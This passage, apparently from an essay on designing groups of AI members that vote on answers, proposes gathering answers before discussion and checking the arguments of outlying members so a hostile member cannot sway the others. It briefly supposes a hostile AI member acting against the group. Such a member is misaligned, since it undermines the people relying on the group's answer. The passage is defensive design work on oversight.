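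An answer's distance from the others is more useful as a warning. The designer could collect all the answers before anyone talks, take the vote, and have someone check the argument of any member whose answer is far from the rest. A hostile member could then waste some of the checker's time but could not change the other votes, and a lone correct member would have its argument checked. This works only if checking an argument is easier than finding it, as it often is with proofs and code but rarely with forecasts or questions of value.
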